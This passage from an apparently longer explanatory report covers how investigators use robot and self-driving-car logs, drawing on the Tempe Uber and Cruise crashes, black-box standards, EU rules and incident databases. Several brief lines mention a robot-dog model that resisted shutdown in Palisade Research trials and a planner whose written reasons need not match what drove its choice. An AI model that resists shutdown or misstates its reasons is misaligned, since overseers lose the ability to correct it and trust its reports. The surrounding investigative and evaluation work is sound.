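Nobody seems to have published a control log from the shop in Saratov, the boxing robot in Medellín or the robot that shot a YouTuber. Investigators of two automated-car crashes in the United States had much better records. Their work shows what can be established from a log and how a log can mislead.

A claim that a robot acted autonomously needs a fairly strict standard of evidence because it means that nobody directed the act. The record should cover every channel through which a person could have sent a command, without gaps, from before the act until the robot came to rest. The investigator should get the original file, not a summary, and at least one independent record should agree with it. Without all this, a careful reporter can write that nobody has identified an operator, but not that the robot acted alone.

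Some invented numbers show why the channels matter. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that there was an operator and that there wasn't, and then finds no commands in the log. If the log would have captured 95% of operators, the probability of an operator falls to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.05

or 5%. But if the log covers only the handset, and half of all operators would have used a phone app, the probability falls only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33%.

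### What must a log contain?

Each item in a useful log tests one or more of the five links in a claim of disobedience.

| What the log holds | What an investigator can learn | Which part of the claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Operator inputs from handsets, headsets and apps | Whether a person ordered the movement | No person directed it |
| Control mode, with the time and cause of each change | Whether remote control, playback or the robot's own software was driving each function | No person directed it; nobody scripted it |
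| Sensor data, including images and sound | Where people stood and what the robot could detect | The event occurred as shown |
| Orders in the form the planner received them | Whether a spoken "stop" arrived as "stop" | An instruction reached the robot |
| The planner's output | Which action the software selected | The robot's own decision process chose the act |
| Motor commands and measured joint positions | Whether the limb went where the software sent it | No fault caused the act |
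| Software version, settings and stored routines | Whether the movement matches a stored file | Nobody scripted it |
| Synchronised clocks | Which event came first | All five |

The log needs both the motor commands and the measured positions. If the software commanded a shoulder joint to move to 10 degrees and it swung to 60, something else moved the arm, such as a fault or a person pulling on it. If the software commanded 60 degrees, the investigator has to trace that command by checking the planner, the stored routines and the operator.

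Clock errors can make a command appear to come after the movement it caused. Suppose a robot's log records the start of a kick at 5.20 seconds past noon, and the handset's log records a button press at 5.35 seconds. If the handset's clock is 0.30 seconds ahead of the robot's, the press came at 5.05 seconds by the robot's clock, before the kick. An investigator can also align a bystander's video with a log by finding an event that appears in both, such as the robot hitting the floor.

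### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system did, and the table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

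| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 | "Vehicle", staying still |
| 3.9 | 72 | "Vehicle", travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
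| 2.6 | 72 | "Bicycle", staying still |
| 2.5 | 72 | "Bicycle", travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the system holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the system off |
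| 0.7 after impact | 60 | The operator brakes |

The system detected the woman in good time but never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not use her past movement to work out her direction. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Engineers had written the one-second delay into the software because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system didn't warn the operator. Afterwards, the car couldn't avoid a crash within the system's braking limit, and in such cases the software was designed only to slow the car gradually. The planner's output and the design documents together show that the car didn't brake hard because it was following its rules, which were bad.

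The control mode recorded at impact can also be misleading. Data from a tablet in the car show that the operator took manual control about 19 minutes before the crash and switched the system back on ten seconds later. The software then drove until 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car returned to manual control. It travelled about 35 centimetres in that final 0.02 seconds. A log that stored only the mode at impact would have shown the human as the driver.

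Investigators needed more than one record to establish what the operator was doing before the crash. She told them that she had been attending to the tablet just before it happened, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet had recorded no touches from her since she switched the system back on. An inward-facing camera had filmed her putting the phone in the centre console and, on the road, looking down towards that spot for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive.

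Uber supplied the driving data while its conduct was under investigation, so the NTSB compared that data with separate recordings from the Volvo's factory-fitted modules. Speed and other vehicle movements matched in the seconds around the impact. The comparison couldn't confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman, because the Volvo modules didn't record that.

In the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which misleadingly suggests that nobody could have seen her earlier. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than in the film. A police officer who drove the SUV slowly towards the spot reported seeing a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet (194 metres), though he knew somebody would be there.

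Because of a communication delay, even this unusually complete record left a small uncertainty about whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one, so knowing that software was driving did not establish who was responsible.

### Cruise: what the video showed and the company didn't mention

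In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). Pulling over may be sensible after a side impact, so the dangerous act followed from the wrong classification.

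In its early communication with some regulators, Cruise accurately said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not mention that it then dragged her, which the car's cameras had recorded. The next day, Cruise met officials and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of nine camera views. According to Cruise's summary of a later investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the video included the dragging, but Cruise did not mention it aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports the firm's finding that transmission problems "impeded or prevented" regulators from seeing that part.

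Some of the people giving the briefing didn't know about the dragging either. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) says they found out while watching the video in the meeting, because colleagues who knew hadn't told them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw did not include the dragging, according to Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's report. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October.

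The recording contradicted the company's account, but only people who saw all of it and knew what to look for would notice. An official watching nine small pictures over a bad connection could easily miss six metres of slow movement. Regulators could have checked the account much more easily if they had immediately received the original file and the car's log, and had been able to replay both to the point where the car finally stopped.

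The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to the federal road-safety regulator, due 30 days after the crash. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal inquiry. The law firm's finding should therefore carry little weight on whether Cruise was honest.

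### Black boxes for robots

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. Robots have no general equivalent. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine an elderly woman who falls at home and whose care robot fails to call for help. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why.

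Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a recorder whose data would include the internal states of any software that applies ethical rules, so an investigator could find out why the robot chose wrongly. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

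*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea of a robot data recorder into a draft standard. The standard has fields for the position the software set for each motor and the position the motor reached, sensor readings, camera images, typed commands, and each decision with its reason. It records the robot's clock time separately from the recorder's, in case the two differ.

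The draft makes nearly all the fields for the robot's operation optional and has none specifically for the control mode or for movements of an operator's headset, though manufacturers can add their own fields. The recorder also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. A recorder that holds 100,000 records and writes 50 a second would fill up in about 33 minutes, so staff who put a robot back to work after an accident could erase the evidence within the hour.

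Winfield's group has tested its recorder in mock accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one involving a powered suit that helps its wearer lift boxes. Volunteers acted out a scuffle in a warehouse in which one man, Mike, fell and accused Paul, who was wearing the suit, of pushing him. Later, Paul was lifting boxes alone when one fell on his face. Two volunteer investigators who did not know the script then interviewed everyone and read the log.

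The investigators correctly concluded that Paul's suit had lost all power in the staged accident. Every value in the log had dropped to zero when he fell, and he said the suit had stopped responding. The organisers had cut the power as part of the script, so the conclusion could be checked, which is seldom possible in real investigations.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which counted slightly in Paul's favour. But because of an unplanned fault that day, the recorder had not captured data from the sensors that read the wearer's muscle signals, which are in effect the operator's inputs. The recorder also took only one reading a second, and a quick shove, like most robot kicks, could begin and end between two readings.

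IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, grades how much an autonomous system reveals to five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of the standard, which has these levels for accident investigators:

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
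|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Level 2 would be enough to solve the invented trade-fair case, since the log would contain the colleague's handset commands. An investigator would need at least level 3 to check a claim that a language-model planner ignored an order, and level 4 to check a claim about its motive. But under the draft, a product complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A robot with a good user manual and no log could qualify, so an investigator learns almost nothing from "complies with IEEE 7001" unless the manufacturer also gives the level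 for each group.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, requires a more specialised recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, the UN group working on such recorders aims to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. DSSAD itself has a narrower purpose, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules. It is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control, and settling liability is a secondary use.

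The recorder stores events such as switching the system on or off and asking the driver to take over. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that handover records help determine who was responsible at the time of an incident, and records of emergency procedures help determine whether the system followed them correctly. The regulation requires timestamps accurate only to about a second. In a crash like the one in Tempe, the recorder could show that the handover came before the impact, but not that it left the driver only 0.02 seconds. It also doesn't store the camera images or classifications that would explain why the car didn't brake.

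The rules are still developing. The UN forum for vehicle regulation endorsed broader guidance on these recorders in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). By early 2026 the working group had moved the guidance into annexes of a planned general regulation on automated driving. Another session report on GlobalAutoRegs records that Sweden asked whether the older Regulation No. 157 would change to match.

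### What will European law require?

The European Union has written some logging into law. The Machinery Regulation, or European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan (2026) of the software company Solid Sands. It contains three duties that could help an investigator:

- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.
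- Its control system must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.
- If the machine's behaviour develops by itself and it can operate with some autonomy, the system must keep data on the decisions of its safety software for one year.

These records would help establish who had changed a robot's software, but they aren't a full control log. The one-year duty covers software with a safety function, such as a program that stops the robot when somebody comes too close. It doesn't clearly cover the planning software that selected a kick or the handset that triggered one. The manufacturer has to keep the five-year and one-year records only so that it can prove the machine meets the regulation if a national authority makes a reasoned request. If a robot kicked a customer in a Berlin shop, the regulation would not entitle the customer or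 a journalist to see the log.

Many robots in the stories so far would also be exempt. The regulation excludes weapons, machinery for military or police use, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes some household appliances, though how far that covers domestic humanoids may be disputed. At trade fairs, exhibitors may show a machine with a sign marking it as non-compliant, provided they protect the public. A prototype that knocks someone down there may therefore have no log that meets the regulation.

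The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them to keep those logs for at least six months. But in July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how this duty applies to machines. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the change should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

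The European Commission now has to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes them, so they may bring back broader logging. Until they do, factory and shop robots in Europe will mostly have to meet the Machinery Regulation's narrower duties.

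### What should a demonstration disclose?

Many claims about what a robot can do by itself come with a film and no log. A film can still be decent evidence if its makers disclose how they made it:

- Playback speed: at four times normal speed, an operator's half-second delay shrinks to about an eighth of a second.
- Cuts: a person can reset the robot or take over between two shots.
- Number of attempts: the film should say how many runs the team made and how many failed.
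- Interventions: these include catching the robot, moving an object into place and pressing a stop button.
- The operator's role: "no remote control" should cover starting the routine and choosing the goal, or say that it doesn't.
- Preparation: a robot that has practised in one room, or has a detailed map of it, may fail in the next.

The number of attempts matters most for claims about reliability. If a robot fails with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time, set

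(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials with no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n for larger n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few trials |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

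One flawless film could thus come from a robot that fails 19 times out of 20, and that figure assumes the makers filmed only once. If the robot fails half the time and the crew films five attempts, the chance of getting at least one good take is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The rule also applies only to the conditions of the test, so 1,000 clean runs in an empty hall don't set an upper limit on the robot's failure rate in a crowded one.

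A film of a robot disobeying needs the same disclosures. If a robot refuses an order once in 40 takes and the channel uploads only the refusal, viewers will think the robot is defiant, even though it obeyed 39 times. Palisade Research reported the robot-dog trials in which the model resisted shutdown and those in which it didn't, so others could calculate the uncertainty in the rate of resistance.

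Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 is an example of what happens without disclosure. Its opening text says that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that the car is driving itself. The video then shows a Model X driving through streets and parking itself. In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, answered questions about the video under oath in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023.

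Elluswamy said the car had followed a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, and that the team had mapped the route in 3D, a capability customers' cars did not have. Drivers had taken over during test runs. A test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to film the car parking with nobody inside. He said the aim was to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy at the time.

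Reuters' headline called the film "staged", which can suggest a hidden driver, but his reported testimony doesn't establish that there was one. The car may have driven the published take by itself. But viewers took the film as evidence of what the car could do on an ordinary road, and to judge that, they needed to know about the map, the interventions and the crash. Nobody could have learned about these from the film. They emerged almost six years later because an employee had to answer questions in a court case.

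### Can the log itself be trusted?

A robot's owner usually owns its log too, and could alter it. The draft standard for the ethical black box offers little protection against this, because its checksum (a short number computed from each record) is designed to catch accidental errors. Anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that makes it much harder to edit a record secretly. Changing a single character in a record changes its hash completely, and there is no practical way to write a different record with the same hash. If each record includes the hash of the one before, an edited record will no longer match the hash stored in the next. The owner could still recompute all the later hashes, so the recorder should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the company. Hashes protect a record only after it is written. If the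 software labels remote control as "autonomous", the hashes will preserve the false label, and investigators will need an independent source, as the NTSB had in the Volvo's modules.

Owners can also withhold a log. They may have legitimate reasons, since a home robot's log can contain private conversations and a company's may contain trade secrets, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a human operator was in control. Suppose the chance of an operator starts at 50%, and that owners hiding an operator would refuse 80% of the time and other owners 50% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of an operator to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The robot may still have acted alone, but a company that claims it did and withholds the log has not proved it. Aviation encourages openness by separating safety investigations from the search for blame, and Winfield and colleagues recommend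 a similar model for robots.

Even a complete and accurate log can be hard to interpret. It may contain every number in a neural network without showing why the robot moved. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of the IEEE standard had trouble deciding whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand the resulting behaviour. A language-model planner may write out reasons in plain English, but the text need not describe what caused its choice. An example is the model that generated text saying it had "chosen chaos" when its charging dock was broken.

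Investigators can learn more by rerunning the same software on the recorded inputs and changing one thing at a time. Suppose a planner drove a robot forward after somebody said "stop". If it continues in 48 of 50 reruns with the order and in 49 of 50 without it, the order made almost no difference, and the planner probably ignored or misread it. If it continues in 48 reruns with the order but in only 10 without it, the order somehow made the robot continue, which would deserve a much closer look. This test requires the exact version of the software that was running at the time. When the planner runs on another company's servers, that company may replace the model before anyone asks for it, so investigators should ask the company on the day of the accident to preserve the old version.

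## Why are accidents and stunts reported as attacks?

Most people learn about a robot incident from a headline and a few seconds of video, and few ever see the robot's control log. The headline and video can both suggest that the robot meant to hurt somebody, partly because of how people interpret movement and partly because of how news outlets copy one another. Incident databases then collect the articles, so an accident or stunt described as an attack can be counted as one.

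### Triangles with motives

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment using a film of about two and a half minutes. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They showed it to 114 students in three groups. The first group, 34 female undergraduates, was told only to "write down what happened", according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. One of them described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living beings, usually people.

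A second group had to answer ten questions, reprinted on a web page titled *Heider and Simmel*. The first was "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", and another asked why the two triangles fought. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% of these students described the big triangle as aggressive or as a bully. Because the questions implied that the triangle was a person and that there had been a fight, the first group's answers are better evidence that people see intentions without prompting.

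*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers were still using the same film 75 years later, so much of the later evidence concerns one short animation that its makers probably designed to tell a story. But a humanoid robot gives viewers more cues than a triangle does, since it has arms to raise and a front that can face somebody. A caption such as "robot attacks customer" also works like the second group's questions, because viewers learn who the aggressor is before they see anything move.

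People can describe a machine as if it were a person without believing it is one. In 2017 a security robot rolled into a fountain in Washington DC. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, lists a headline about the robot "throwing itself into a watery grave", but classes the event as unintentional. Hardly any reader can have believed the robot was suicidal. Jokes about robot attacks are harder to recognise, because robots do injure people.

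In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart had 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new type of fertiliser, and varied how capable the system was. People were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it had known about the risk. They also seemed to shift more blame from the human user to the system when the system was more sophisticated. The study used a written story and didn't test how people judge a kick on film, but it suggests that a reporter who calls a robot "advanced AI" may make readers less likely to blame the person holding the remote control.

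### A story older than the machines

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, and derives from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh, and they rise up and kill every human except one. The first audiences therefore learned the word from a story about a robot revolt, decades before anyone sold an industrial robot.

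In 1932 newspapers reported that a robot called Alpha had shot its maker, Harry May, in England. Alpha was a large metal figure that fired a pistol at a target as part of its act. In one version of the story, it raised its arm, aimed at May and fired. In another version from the time, the pistol went off early while May was placing it in Alpha's hand, and the discharge burned him. The second version is much more likely, because a burn suggests that May's hand was right beside the gun. A shot aimed from across a stage would have either wounded him with a bullet or missed.

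A death at a Volkswagen plant became world news partly because of a coincidence of names. On 29 June 2015 a contractor in his early twenties was helping to set up a stationary robot in Baunatal, Germany, when it gripped him and crushed him against a metal plate. A Volkswagen spokesman said the company's first findings pointed to human error, not a fault in the robot. The company had an interest in that explanation, and prosecutors were still considering whether to charge anyone. But the accident resembles many of the factory deaths described earlier, in which someone was working within reach of a machine that still had power.

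Two days later Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times reporter, wrote on Twitter that a robot had killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. Her name resembles that of Sarah Connor, the heroine whom machines try to kill in the *Terminator* films, and a new film in the series opened in the United States that day. People shared the post widely and replied with jokes, until O'Connor wrote that she was uncomfortable with the reaction and reminded them that somebody had died.

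Her original post was accurate, but it spread for a reason unrelated to how the man died. Heavy coverage is therefore poor evidence that a case is unusual. Hardly any of the 41 American deaths in Layne's count became world news.

### How a fright in Macau became an "arrest"

At about 9 pm on 5 March 2026, police in Macau, China, received a report that a woman needed help. According to the police account in *Macau* (2026), by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, the woman, who was in her seventies, had been looking at her phone and got a fright when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. It hadn't touched or injured her, but she felt ill, went to hospital and was later discharged. The robot belonged to a tutoring centre, and an employee was operating it as a test for future promotions.

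A 16-second video shows an elderly woman shouting at a humanoid robot, which raises its arms. The Online Citizen's *Elderly woman taken to hospital after being frightened by humanoid robot* (2026) describes the gesture "as if surrendering". Geekspin's *A humanoid robot was arrested for frightening a 70-year-old woman* says the robot raised its arms toward the woman, "further fueling the chaos". The two reports interpret the gesture differently, but the operator may simply have triggered a stored movement.

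Officers then led the robot away, one with a hand on it. Police later stressed that they "did not seize" it, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*, but Lusa reports that officers took it away to prevent further incidents. Both can be true if the officers walked the robot off the street without confiscating it. Police told the operator to be more careful, and the woman did not press charges.

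An early report in The Online Citizen, on 10 March, described police "detaining both the robot and a suspected operator". Mok put "arrested" in quotation marks in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* and explained that social media users were joking. IBTimes UK's headline *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* has quotation marks around "harassing" but not "detain". On 16 March, eleven days after the event, an X account announced as breaking news that police had "Arrested a Robot in China". IBTimes UK reproduced the post in *Humanoid Robot 'Arrested' After Elderly Woman Is Taken To Hospital*. Geekspin, which credits The U.S. Sun, left the quotation marks out of its headline.

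None of these writers had to invent anything for the joke to turn into a fact. Suppose that each outlet keeps the quotation marks 80% of the time and that nobody ever puts them back. After five retellings, the chance that they are still there is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The same thing can happen to "allegedly" and "appeared to".

The Asia Business Daily's *It Snuck Up Behind an Elderly Woman* says that the robot "threatened" the woman while someone controlled it remotely. The article relays a New York Post story that cited local media. Geekspin describes a mix of autonomous movement and remote supervision. If Geekspin is right, the robot's own software may have chosen where to stop. But no report mentions an instruction to keep away from pedestrians, so there is no evidence that the robot disobeyed anyone.

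The woman's distress was real, however. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that the robot had stopped behind her in a narrow pedestrian lane and its lights alarmed her when she turned. Legislators afterwards called for stricter rules. A fact-checker who wrote only that police hadn't arrested a robot would have been right, but would have left out that the robot frightened her.

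### From headlines to database entries

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, turns news articles into records of AI incidents. The company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger model classifies the rest. Models then classify the individual articles, and the most common classification becomes the event's label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles. The OECD does not check whether the articles are true.

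The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. If harm is only plausible, the event is a hazard. Neither definition requires the system to have acted alone.

The OECD entry on Saratov classifies the robot as an AI system partly because of its "humanoid form". It calls the scene an incident "whether autonomous or remotely controlled". The definition of an incident allows this, because a person who controls the robot remotely is still using the system. But the entry also relies on "realized harm or risk of harm", and risk alone should have made the scene a hazard rather than an incident.

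Another entry, OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), is about a conference in Beijing, but the explanation of its label discusses what appears to be the same scene, with a store attendant that reacted aggressively to a push. The explanation adds that the "staged nature of the event does not negate the real risk". A researcher who read only the title would count this as an incident involving police robots in Beijing.

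Entries also don't match events one to one. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) and OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), dated three days apart, seem to describe the same video of an H1 hanging from a stand. In the first, the robot "attacked an engineer", and in the second it is "attempting to free itself". Both list physical injury as a type of harm, although nobody was hurt. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) instead combines two events in one entry, a collision with an elderly spectator in Chengdu and a robot's fall on a stage in Shenzhen.

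Some entries contain both an accusation and a reason to doubt it. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes the supposed attack in Tianjin to a programming or sensor error, and a news story in the AI Incident Database quotes the organisers calling it a "simple robot failure". The summary in OECD's *Saudi Humanoid Robot Accused of Inappropriate Behavior at Launch Event* (2024) says a robot "allegedly" touched a reporter, but the explanation of the label states as fact that the robot "independently performed" the groping.

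Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce many wrong entries if most of what it reads is irrelevant. The OECD says that its models analyse about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Suppose that ten of these really are incidents or hazards, and that the models catch nine of them but wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. The share of accepted events that belong in the database is then

9 ÷ (9 + 9.9) ≈ 0.48

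or less than half. These error rates are invented, and the second round of classification is there to reduce mistakes.

### What the other databases require

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five questions for the database's editors. They ask whether there is a specific event, whether the editor can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. The question about cause includes a test of whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The editors don't decide whether every allegation is true, so titles should contain words such as "allegedly" where the facts are in doubt. The database's entry on the injury at Tesla's Austin factory is titled "A Robot at a Tesla Factory in Texas Allegedly Injured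 an Engineer", although one of the articles filed under it is NewsNation's *Robot attacked Tesla engineer at Texas factory* (2023).

The guide also counts an incident as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power, because something outside the system prevented an injury. An incident usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The H1 film could therefore qualify as near harm without any claim that the robot attacked.

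The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving commercial robots, requires each case to have news reports from two independent web domains or a single document from a regulator or court. Its entry *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* relies on one OSHA document. On 5 February 2019, an employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm ruptured the employee's intestines. The document is strong evidence of the injury, but the summary doesn't explain why the arm moved.

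The three sets of rules could treat the Macau case differently. The OECD's models might well classify it as an incident, because the woman needed hospital treatment. An editor at the AI Incident Database could reject it, because a remote-controlled puppet with no AI might have frightened her just as much. The Machine Record could easily find two domains that covered it, but their reports would have to be independent, because a second site that rewrites The U.S. Sun's article adds no new evidence.

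| Database | What a count can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | How much news its models classify as AI harm or risk | The number of separate events, or of injuries |
| AI Incident Database | Which kinds of harm people have publicly alleged | Comparisons of how safe different robots are |
| The Machine Record | A minimum number of documented cases | How often robots injure people |

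Like Layne's count of deaths, these counts don't measure risk. Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting theirs as safety rates, and add that a lack of records doesn't show a lack of incidents. The OECD's page also gives two different averages for new entries, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. None of the databases' entry rules requires evidence that a robot acted without an operator, so their totals aren't counts of autonomous attacks.

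### False alarms and missed injuries

Research on tornadoes gives good evidence that false alarms can make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The effect for robots may be much weaker, because viral clips don't tell people to take shelter immediately as tornado warnings do. Still, someone who has seen many fake robot attacks may stand too close to a real robot.

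But people who dismiss every clip will also dismiss real injuries. An Infobae round-up lists the Saratov scene with the Tesla engineer's injury and a case in which a dancing G1 hit a boy in the face. A reader who learns that the shop may have staged the Saratov fight could easily dismiss the whole list. In Saratov, too, one kick seems to have hit an employee, and it may have hurt even if the scene was staged.

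A correction can also distract readers from a more serious problem. Infobae, citing the official report on the Tesla accident, reports that nearly one in 21 workers at the Austin plant was injured that year, compared with a car industry average of one in 30. Those figures cover all injuries, not only those involving robots. Even after the headline is corrected, they are a better reason to worry about the plant than the word "attack".

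How likely a claim has to be before someone acts on it depends on what they plan to do. It is worth checking a clip if

p × cost of missing a real injury > (1 − p) × cost of a wasted check

where p is the probability that it shows a real injury. If missing an injury is 50 times as bad as wasting an afternoon, the check is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Printing "robot attacks worker" requires much more. If wrongly printing that headline is four times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the probability that the robot really attacked has to be above 4/5, or 80%. A clip with a 10% chance of showing a real injury therefore justifies a call to the hospital but not the headline. If the hospital confirms the injury, a reporter can publish that at once and say that nobody yet knows what made the robot move.

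## Which safety measures do the documented incidents support?

Operators can make a repeat less likely without settling whether a robot "attacked" someone. In most of the injuries described so far, a person stood within reach of a machine that had power, so the best-supported measures keep people out of reach or cut the power. Cutting the power works well for a factory arm but makes a humanoid fall over.

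### Locks, gates and restarts in factories

A lockout under US workplace rules goes roughly like this:

1. The team lists every source of energy in the machine, including hydraulic pressure, compressed air and raised parts that could drop.
2. It warns everyone who works with the machine and stops it in the normal way.
3. Somebody opens the main switch and closes the supply valves.
4. Each person who is going in puts a padlock on the switch and keeps the key.
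5. The team releases stored energy, for example by bleeding off hydraulic pressure and propping up a raised arm.
6. Somebody presses the start button to check that nothing moves, then sets the control back to "off".
7. After the work, the team removes its tools and counts everyone out. Each person takes off their own padlock, and only then does anyone restore the power.

The padlocks prevent restarts like the one at Goseong. The fifth step matters for machines like the one in Dunedin. Its carriage ran on hydraulics, so switching off the electricity alone might not have made the machine safe.

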